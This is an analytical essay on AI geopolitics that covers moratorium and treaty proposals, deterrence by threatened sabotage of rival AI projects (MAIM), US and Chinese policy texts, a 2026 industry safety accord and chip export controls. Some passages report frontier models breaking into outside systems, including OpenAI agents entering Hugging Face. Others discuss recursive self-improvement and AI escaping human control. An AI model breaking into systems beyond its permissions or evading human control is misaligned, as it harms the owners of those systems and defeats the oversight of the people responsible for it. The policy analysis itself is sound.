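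Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so. Writing in 2025, they took the movement of researchers between countries, the publication of many frontier models and the low level of government investment as signs that no all-out race had begun. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues were still not convinced that one had. Neither paper offers much guidance on whether a government should race if it has concluded that an all-out race is under way.

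Rendall and colleagues do suggest one step a country could take without an agreement, which is to share what it learns about making AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so sharing safety research makes sense under both framings, provided the research does not also help the rival build more capable systems.

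### Should nobody build superintelligence?

These papers mainly argue against haste and rivalry. A slow, cooperative project might avoid much of the danger they describe. To conclude that nobody should build superintelligence for now, one also has to believe the risk would be unacceptable even without a race.

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI.

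The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a treaty. Under its draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a model and track advanced chips to enforce the limit. The treaty would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI.

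Tracking chips is easier to verify than restricting research, because an inspector can find a large data centre much more easily than a new idea. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a limit on computing power would become less effective over time. This is a good reason to restrict research as well. They also question whether governments would accept the necessary monitoring.

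In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that governments would keep to a moratorium. Armed forces want some of the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma neither side wants to cheat unless it expects the other to, but this helps only if both governments fear superintelligence enough.

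A ban would also delay the benefits of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that well-designed AI might cure diseases, slow ageing and greatly increase economic growth, and that people would gain from having these benefits sooner. A temporary ban would postpone them for humanity as a whole, whereas extinction would prevent them permanently, so a fairly small risk could justify some delay. But people who died during the ban would never receive them, and there would be more such people if it lasted for decades. The conditions in the Statement set no time limit, and researchers may find it hard to agree that superintelligence is safe without studying systems close to it.

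Enforcement creates another problem. In a 2023 article for Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of conflict might deter cheating without such a policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect enforcement to need very strong measures and find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions.

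An organisation that could shut down any data centre in the world would have enormous power. If it also held the confiscated chips, it might be able to build the system it existed to prevent. Rival governments could share the authority, but any of them might then block action against its own companies or allies. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain who would oversee the enforcer, a problem that supporters of a race also face with the winner.

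### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* draws on both framings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They want governments to deter any country from trying to dominate the world through AI, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and continue to compete in other ways.

Hendrycks and colleagues call their form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one country tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centres. A clear trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human help. Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of attack as a reason not to race,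 while Hendrycks and colleagues want to organise that threat to deter countries from racing.

The threat follows mainly from the relative-advantage framing, because each government fears what a rival would do with superintelligence. But recursive self-improvement might also escape human control, so even the racing country's allies would have reason to object. This absolute-harm argument would apply no matter who built the system.

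Keeping AI from terrorists follows from the absolute-harm framing. To do this, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models. Their advice on competition, which includes making more chips at home and producing more drones, follows from the relative-advantage framing. Competition can conflict with deterrence, because as it improves each country's AI, it brings a recursion closer and may make it harder for rivals to tell when one has begun.

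*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and two co-authors objected that a country loses about as much by halting its AI project as by having rivals destroy it. If so, the country might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. The objection is serious because a threat deters only if ignoring it is worse than obeying it.

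Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it does not stop the project. The country would have to spend heavily on protection, it might choose a less dangerous method than a recursion, and its rivals would learn how determined it was. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect rivals to threaten increasingly severe responses. These threats would give the country a stronger reason to stop, but it would then be acting more from fear of a wider conflict than from fear of losing the project.

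Rivals also have to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that they would find it harder to observe one another's progress than MAIM allows for. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes a race to superintelligence more dangerous with or without MAIM. They are right, but MAIM depends on good information more than most alternatives do, since a government that misreads the evidence could attack too early or too late.

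David Abecassis of MIRI objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have this taking months to years. They also think a vague threshold can deter, since the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. But outsiders may not notice when people stop making the last few decisions in a company's AI research.

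The benefits of sabotage are also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that destroying a data centre would not stop better algorithms and chips from making the next project easier. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, rivals would be left with missile strikes. A government with poor intelligence might then bomb a nuclear-armed country by mistake. Countries that expect to fight over AI might also train their systems to seek power. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence outright, because sabotage could win time for safety research and an unrestrained race could also lead to war.

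Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raised a different doubt, that neither country may be able to gain a decisive advantage because American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. If they are right, sabotage would be a dangerous response to an exaggerated threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into a very large one. Their case for MAIM therefore depends on the same assumption about sudden progress that Katzke and Futerman borrow from supporters of a race.

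Some RAND researchers want stability without threats of sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also treats an all-out race as a serious danger to the United States. It proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient.

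Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if rivals can still disrupt each other's projects. Resilience makes an attack less worthwhile, so it should reassure a government that fears losing its own AI programme. But if a country were about to lose control of a superintelligence, the same protection would make it harder for others to stop the project.

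## What governments have written

Officials in Washington, Beijing and London have put both framings into strategies, orders and summit statements, often into the same document. Readers can separate the two by asking who is in danger, what threatens them, and what anyone has to do about it. A document's operative clauses are better evidence than its preamble of what the government was willing to give up, because they require someone to act, which usually costs money or offends somebody. The preamble explains why the government is acting, and its drafters can easily include every concern they have.

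Operative clauses also differ in legal force. A US president's executive order binds federal agencies, but it can bind companies only if a law gives the president that power. A strategy or action plan mostly makes recommendations. A summit declaration has no legal force, although a government that ignores one may lose credibility.

### The United States before 2025

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its final report, from March 2021, was mainly about relative advantage, with China as the rival. The commissioners wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They proposed doubling federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, making the armed forces ready for AI by 2025, and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips.

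The commissioners took the danger to everyone most seriously in the case of nuclear weapons. They wanted the United States to declare that only humans would decide to use these weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would honour it. These were recommendations, though the commissioners attached draft laws for Congress to pass.

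President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 named dangers including fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, as well as threats to national security. Its strongest clause relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The clause required companies that trained very large models to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Until the Commerce Department set another threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

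President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined dangerous models as those that could help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. This definition had little to do with China and fits the absolute-harm framing. However, the order only required companies to disclose their test results, so a developer could still have released a model that failed every test. Biden also told agencies to attract foreign AI researchers and strengthen American leadership abroad, which fits the relative-advantage framing. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

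Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 put American leadership first, starting with its title. He told intelligence agencies to watch for foreign threats to the American AI industry, and told other agencies to bring in skilled researchers and help companies build data centres. He also ordered the government's AI Safety Institute to seek to test at least two frontier models before their release, though companies could refuse. A stricter companion framework forbade military and intelligence agencies to remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. This ban is one of the few binding American rules against a danger that the United States shares with its rivals.

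### Trump's plan and order

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes two of his warnings in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Vance said too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he accused authoritarian regimes of using stolen AI for military power, surveillance and propaganda. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's joint statement.

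Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of its 90 or so proposals were about building faster, exporting American technology and removing regulation. For example, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it certain funds. But the plan also acknowledged that developers poorly understand how frontier models work. It proposed research into interpreting and controlling these models, government tests for dangerous abilities, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The plan called its proposals "recommended policy actions", and agencies still had to find the money and legal authority for each one.

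The plan's critics tend to remember its first line, about a race for global dominance. The plan also includes safety measures, which are a reason not to judge the whole document by that line. These measures are compatible with the goal of dominance, because a government that wants to win can still want to know whether its own models are safe to use.

The title of Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, is "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), which names aims from both framings. The order's requirements for companies were less clear. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about the rules for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. When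 officials settle the details in private, outsiders cannot check whether the rules serve the government's stated aims.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia each promised four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

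1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to make the same checks.
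4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's promises are about absolute harm. The signatories wrote of "a safe future for everyone", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). But none of the four layers commits a company to slow down or specifies a result that would stop it from releasing a model. Each company also finds its own auditor.

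The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to make the measures law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

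The accord's name can mislead because, on the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. In American documents after that date, "super intelligence" can therefore mean any AI, including an ordinary chatbot, and its use does not show that officials are thinking about systems that far exceed human ability.

### Does talk of a race cause deregulation?

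Abiri argues that officials and companies have turned rivalry with China into a general argument against regulation. Under this argument, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead, because extra speed does more for its security than oversight could. One of his examples is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters had warned that without the ban America would lose the AI race to China. In a submission to the government that March, OpenAI described the CCP as "determined to overtake us by 2030".

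Abiri accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation does not serve it. He thinks leads disappear too quickly to be worth the sacrifice, since the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also thinks good regulation does little economic harm, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. He expects that without rules, cyberattacks and disinformation will get worse first, more people will later gain access to biological weapons, and companies will eventually deploy systems that nobody can control. If every country deregulates to get ahead, all of them become less safe, a result he calls mutually assured deregulation.

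His claim about how regulation affects innovation is the least secure because, as he notes, much of the research on the subject concerns environmental rules. A car maker that spends a year meeting an emissions standard can still sell cars afterwards, whereas people who believe in a race to superintelligence think a single year could decide it. The shrinking gap is also weaker evidence than it looks, since there can be a lag of several months even when test scores are similar.

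It is even harder to show that talk of a race causes deregulation, because other motives could explain the same policies. The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The promise did not mention China. In Paris, Vance also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. People with these views would probably oppose AI regulation even if China had no AI industry. Abiri himself says that the Regulation Sacrifice persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If he is right, talk of a race may serve more to justify deregulation than to cause it.

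Talk of an AI race has not been enough by itself to produce deregulation, though it probably helps people who already oppose a rule defend their position. Biden's officials spoke of competition with China but also added reporting requirements for companies. Chinese officials describe AI as an area of great-power rivalry, yet since 2023 they have required most public chatbots to pass a security assessment. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, despite warnings about China.

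### China's plans to lead and its warnings

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also called for research on AI's risks and for international cooperation on rules. Americans who fear losing an AI race often cite the 2030 target, but MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites the same plan as early evidence that China was willing to work with others on governance.

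China's later documents for foreign audiences put cooperation first. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Foreign Ministry supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and said that developers should keep AI under human control. It also opposed technological barriers and exclusive groups of countries. On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump's plan appeared, the ministry published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that called for a widely recognised safety framework and for more computing infrastructure and open-source development. China helped found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026.

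At the World AI Conference that July, Xi Jinping urged governments to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control". MIRI also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries". It quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations as well, who in 2023 wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence and chose statements that support that aim, leaving out China's ambition to lead. But the quotations show that senior Chinese officials were talking about loss of control well before 2026.

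None of these documents requires anyone to slow down. The most specific demands in them are for access to technology. If AI safety depends on every country's help, as Chinese diplomats say, export controls on China look like an obstacle to safety as well as to Chinese industry.

#### The minister of state security

In September 2026, Chen Yixin, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. He wrote mostly for Chinese officials. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the essay's opening, in which Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". He repeats Xi's instruction to keep the initiative in developing and governing AI, and treats innovation as the driving force of policy and security as its baseline.

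Many of the dangers Chen feared were dangers to the Party. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he warned that AI could help hostile forces spread political rumours cheaply and on a huge scale, foreign spies gather Chinese data, and attackers find flaws in essential infrastructure. He also complained about foreign restrictions on advanced technology. He proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks, new laws, and more research on chips and software.

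Neither framing quite fits the Chinese Communist Party's fear of losing political control. A lead over the United States would not protect the Party from dissidents who used Chinese models, so more is at stake than relative advantage. Yet the Party's fall would not be a catastrophe for everyone, so the absolute-harm framing does not quite fit either. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. This complicates any agreement on keeping AI "under human control", since a Chinese official may partly mean control by the Party. Despite Chen's warnings, Beijing was dismissing American calls for a slowdown at the time, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*.

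#### The *Qiushi* essay

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried a commentary on loss of control. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people would lose control completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong blamed the American preference for letting markets lead, and concluded that the answer was certainly not to stop developing AI.

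In the November essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) went further, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves extremely fast, AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. It added that no single country could manage such risks alone.

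This language fits the absolute-harm framing, but it takes up about one sentence of a long essay. Qing devotes far more space to other grievances, such as the fact that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing condemns export controls and groups that exclude poorer countries, calls for safety red lines without saying where they lie, and wants to leave industry room to experiment. Because full agreement is unlikely soon, the essay recommends that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects is a sensible start, but it would not directly help prevent an intelligence explosion.

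Readers disagree about whether the essay marks a change of policy. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Much of the essay's wording on safety, including the promise to always keep AI under human control, repeats Xi's July speech, but the clause about human survival stands out.

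*Qiushi*'s website ran that passage again on 27 November, eight days after Xi met Trump, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"). The editors evidently approved of the passage, so it was probably not a mistake. But the Party often lets its journals discuss ideas it hasn't adopted. A law, a budget or an instruction to Chinese laboratories that expressed the same fear would be clearer evidence of a change in policy.

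### Statements that governments made together

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at a British summit in November 2023, is the best-known joint text about shared danger. The 28 countries that signed it, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that many of the risks needed an international response. They resolved to study the risks together, support scientific research and meet again. Each government remained free to choose its own policies, which probably explains how so many could agree.

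Later summits moved away from this emphasis. MeriTalk contrasts Bletchley's focus on safety with the 2026 New Delhi Declaration, which favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation. That was close to the Trump administration's position.

The United States and China reached their clearest agreement on AI in November 2024, when Biden and Xi publicly said that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine, but it also removed a reason for each to fear the other.

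Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. Before they met at the White House on 24 September, Rapley (2026) suggested in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Xi might respond to a request to slow down by telling Trump to deal with his own runaway AI. Axios reported that the US government afterwards announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both could help prevent a war or contain an accident, but neither requires anyone to develop AI more slowly.

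The United States and China left different records of their November meeting in Shenzhen. The American account came mostly from spoken remarks, such as Trump's about "joint guardrails" and Bessent's about keeping humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no agreement on military decisions in any written statement released after the talks. China's official record is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail. Beijing published a general commitment to human control, but the more specific promise that Washington described had not been written down, so either government could later deny having agreed to anything specific.

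On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. This warning fits the absolute-harm framing. He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait until governments have agreed on principles.

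### Which framing governs the operative clauses?

The table sets the main measures for national advantage beside those against a danger to everyone.

| Text | For national advantage | Against a danger to everyone | Force of the measures against shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Attract researchers; lead abroad | Report large training runs and safety tests | Binding on companies until Trump revoked it |
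| Biden's memorandum (2024) | Protect and expand the American industry | Test frontier models; keep humans in nuclear decisions | Tests voluntary for companies; nuclear rule binding on agencies |
| AI Action Plan (2025) | Build faster; deregulate; export | Study how to control models; test for dangerous abilities | Recommendations |
| White House accord (2026) | No direct measure | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
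| China's development plan (2017) | Lead the world by 2030 | Research risks; cooperate on rules | State guidance |
| China's governance initiative (2023) | End barriers to technology | Test by level of risk; discuss a UN institution | Proposals |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | No direct measure | Study risks together | Political promise |

Governments have used most of their money and legal force to pursue relative advantage. They fund research and build data centres, and the United States also uses export rules to keep advanced chips from China. For dangers that everyone shares, they mostly ask for reporting, testing, auditing and monitoring. Apart from the rules on nuclear weapons, the measures in the table leave developers free to build and release any system. The American government came closest to stopping one with the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models.

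The difference between binding and voluntary measures may partly reflect the powers a government already has, as well as its priorities. Congress has given presidents broad power over exports but has passed no general law on training dangerous models, so Biden had to rely on an act from 1950. A president who feared both dangers equally would still find it easier to restrict China than to restrict an American company.

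Motives are even harder to infer from these documents. Many agencies revise an official text and add their own concerns, so there may be no single motive behind it. Parts of the record are also secret, including a classified annex to Biden's memorandum and most of the Chinese leadership's internal discussions. The same clause can serve opposite aims. The companies that signed the accord may have feared losing control of their models, or hoped that voluntary promises would prevent a law. Trump may have wanted safer AI, or a way to reassure the public without slowing the industry.

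A government's public statements are weak evidence of what it fears when they also serve its interests. China gains if Washington relaxes its controls out of fear of catastrophe, and American officials please a powerful industry when they promise to win. A government would give better evidence of its fears by accepting a disadvantage it could have avoided. For example, China could publish safety tests of its own best models, or the United States could make the accord's audits compulsory while its companies are still ahead.

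## Chips: withhold them, sell them or cap them

The US government has put more legal force behind export controls on chips than behind almost any other AI policy. Chips are easier to control than ideas, which a researcher can take to a rival, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and few companies can make good ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. American officials have used this concentrated supply to withhold chips from China, to ration them worldwide, and to sell them to China on conditions, saying each time that the policy served national security.

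### From withholding to rationing

In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the limit shut out every AI chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. The bureau said that China could use such chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and monitor its citizens. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an early analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the aim more broadly, as an attempt to "strangle" Chinese AI. It argued that because China's armed forces can draw on the best commercial technology, the United States could not hold them back without holding back companies too.

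The officials who set the first limits underestimated what a developer could do with many weaker chips, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains, and relied too much on a limit on how fast chips exchange data, which manufacturers could easily get around. The bureau revised the limits in October 2023 and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The main measure is now total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The strictest controls cover chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and smaller chips above 1,600 if their performance is high enough for their area. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI, has a TPP of about 15,800.

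A week before Biden left office in January 2025, his officials went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. "Diffusion" here meant proliferation. The rule treated countries in three ways:

- Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying with few restrictions.
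- Most other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) puts this at roughly 50,000 H100s. A government could double its allocation by reaching an agreement with Washington, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, and companies that accepted security checks could buy more outside it. Each buyer could also order up to 1,700 H100s without using any of the allocation, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*.
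- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the strict rules that already applied to them.

Officials defended the rule with both framings. They wrote that the United States had to keep its technological lead and that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical and biological weapons. They added that slower proliferation would leave time to understand the risks of each generation of models before the largest clusters spread around the world. That is an absolute-harm argument, although the rule left American companies free to build clusters of any size at home.

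Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and allies, announced that it would not enforce it. A few weeks earlier CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had suggested keeping caps only for countries that might leap ahead of the United States, naming the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Trump instead treated the Gulf as a market. McGuire writes that the 35,000 advanced chips Washington planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025 had half the computing power of all the Huawei AI chips made in China that year. In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, so that other countries would build on American technology rather than China's.

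### Sales to China and rented chips

Trump's policy towards China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, and later allowed them again. On 8 December it announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms in January. Officials would judge each licence application on its merits, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and was already on sale in the United States. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The seller had to show that the sale would not delay any American buyer's order, and an independent American laboratory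 had to test the chips. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who used them remotely.

Chinese companies could rent chips that they were barred from buying. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, a practice Anthropic cites as a loophole. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how the speech-recognition company iFlytek rented access to A100s soon after the first controls. There was also doubt about whether subsidiaries abroad needed licences. On 31 May 2026 the government told exporters that Chinese-owned firms in places such as Malaysia still needed them, Quartz (2026) reported. But the same guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let legitimate data centres keep operating.

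Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a stricter rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule.

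The bureau has clearer authority over the export of chips than over their use via the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill, which the House of Representatives had passed in January 2026, that would give the bureau explicit power over remote access. The November rule instead relies on the authority over exports, making foreign operators choose between their Chinese customers and their supply of American hardware.

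### Two ways to stay ahead

These reversals reflect a disagreement among people who all want the United States to lead.

Supporters of withholding chips expect a shortage to slow Chinese developers at every stage. A company with fewer chips runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers, so it earns less to spend on the next model. The policy can work only if models depend heavily on compute, China cannot make enough chips or obtain them elsewhere, and the advantage arrives before Chinese manufacturers catch up. Rhodium Group's *All In* called the 2023 controls a bet that time was on America's side.

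Supporters of selling expect Chinese developers to build their software around Nvidia's chips and find it hard to switch. Huawei would then lose customers and the revenue to improve its own chips, while Nvidia would earn more for research. Washington could also threaten to cut off supplies in a later dispute. Nvidia has a strong position to protect, with 81% of the world's revenue from data-centre chips, according to IDC figures in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing*. But supporters need to show that American chips would replace Chinese ones instead of adding to them, and that Beijing would let the dependence last.

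Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, disputed the second point before a Senate subcommittee. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants China to be independent of foreign suppliers and other countries to depend on China, so it would use American chips only until China's own were good enough. He compared this to telecommunications, where he said China used foreign technology to fill gaps until its subsidised companies could push out their competitors.

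McGuire disputes the first point. He thinks Chinese demand for compute is so far above supply that companies would buy every H200 they could get and every Huawei chip as well. Three million H200s in 2026 would be about 9% of Nvidia's output by computing power, and more than twice what Huawei could make that year even on generous assumptions. Those chips would give China a level of compute in 2026 that it could not reach alone until 2028 or 2029.

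Recent events weaken the case that selling chips to China would make it dependent on them. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, a move McGuire took for a negotiating tactic, and regulatory uncertainty held up H200 shipments. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). In May, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that his company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast. Cheap supplies will not easily make a government dependent if it turns chips away because it fears dependence. However, supporters of selling had predicted that Huawei would grow if Nvidia left. How much that growth matters depends on how many good chips Huawei can produce.

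### How short of chips is China?

| Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Huawei makes 5% of Nvidia's computing output in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027 | McGuire, on generous assumptions about Huawei |
| Huawei makes under 3% of Nvidia's output, falling to 1% by 2027 | McGuire, on middling assumptions |
| Huawei makes 1–2% of American output in 2026 | Institute for Progress |
| The United States has about 11 times China's compute, if it tightens its restrictions | A study that Anthropic cites |

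Anthropic quotes the 4% and 2% figures, which are the high end of McGuire's range. They are based on Huawei producing two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice his middle estimate. The Institute for Progress estimate comes from David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute. McGuire and the institute both support withholding chips or are cited by people who do, but they state their assumptions. Huawei's published plans are also consistent with their estimates, since its first new chips for 2026 are less powerful on paper than its best chip of 2025.

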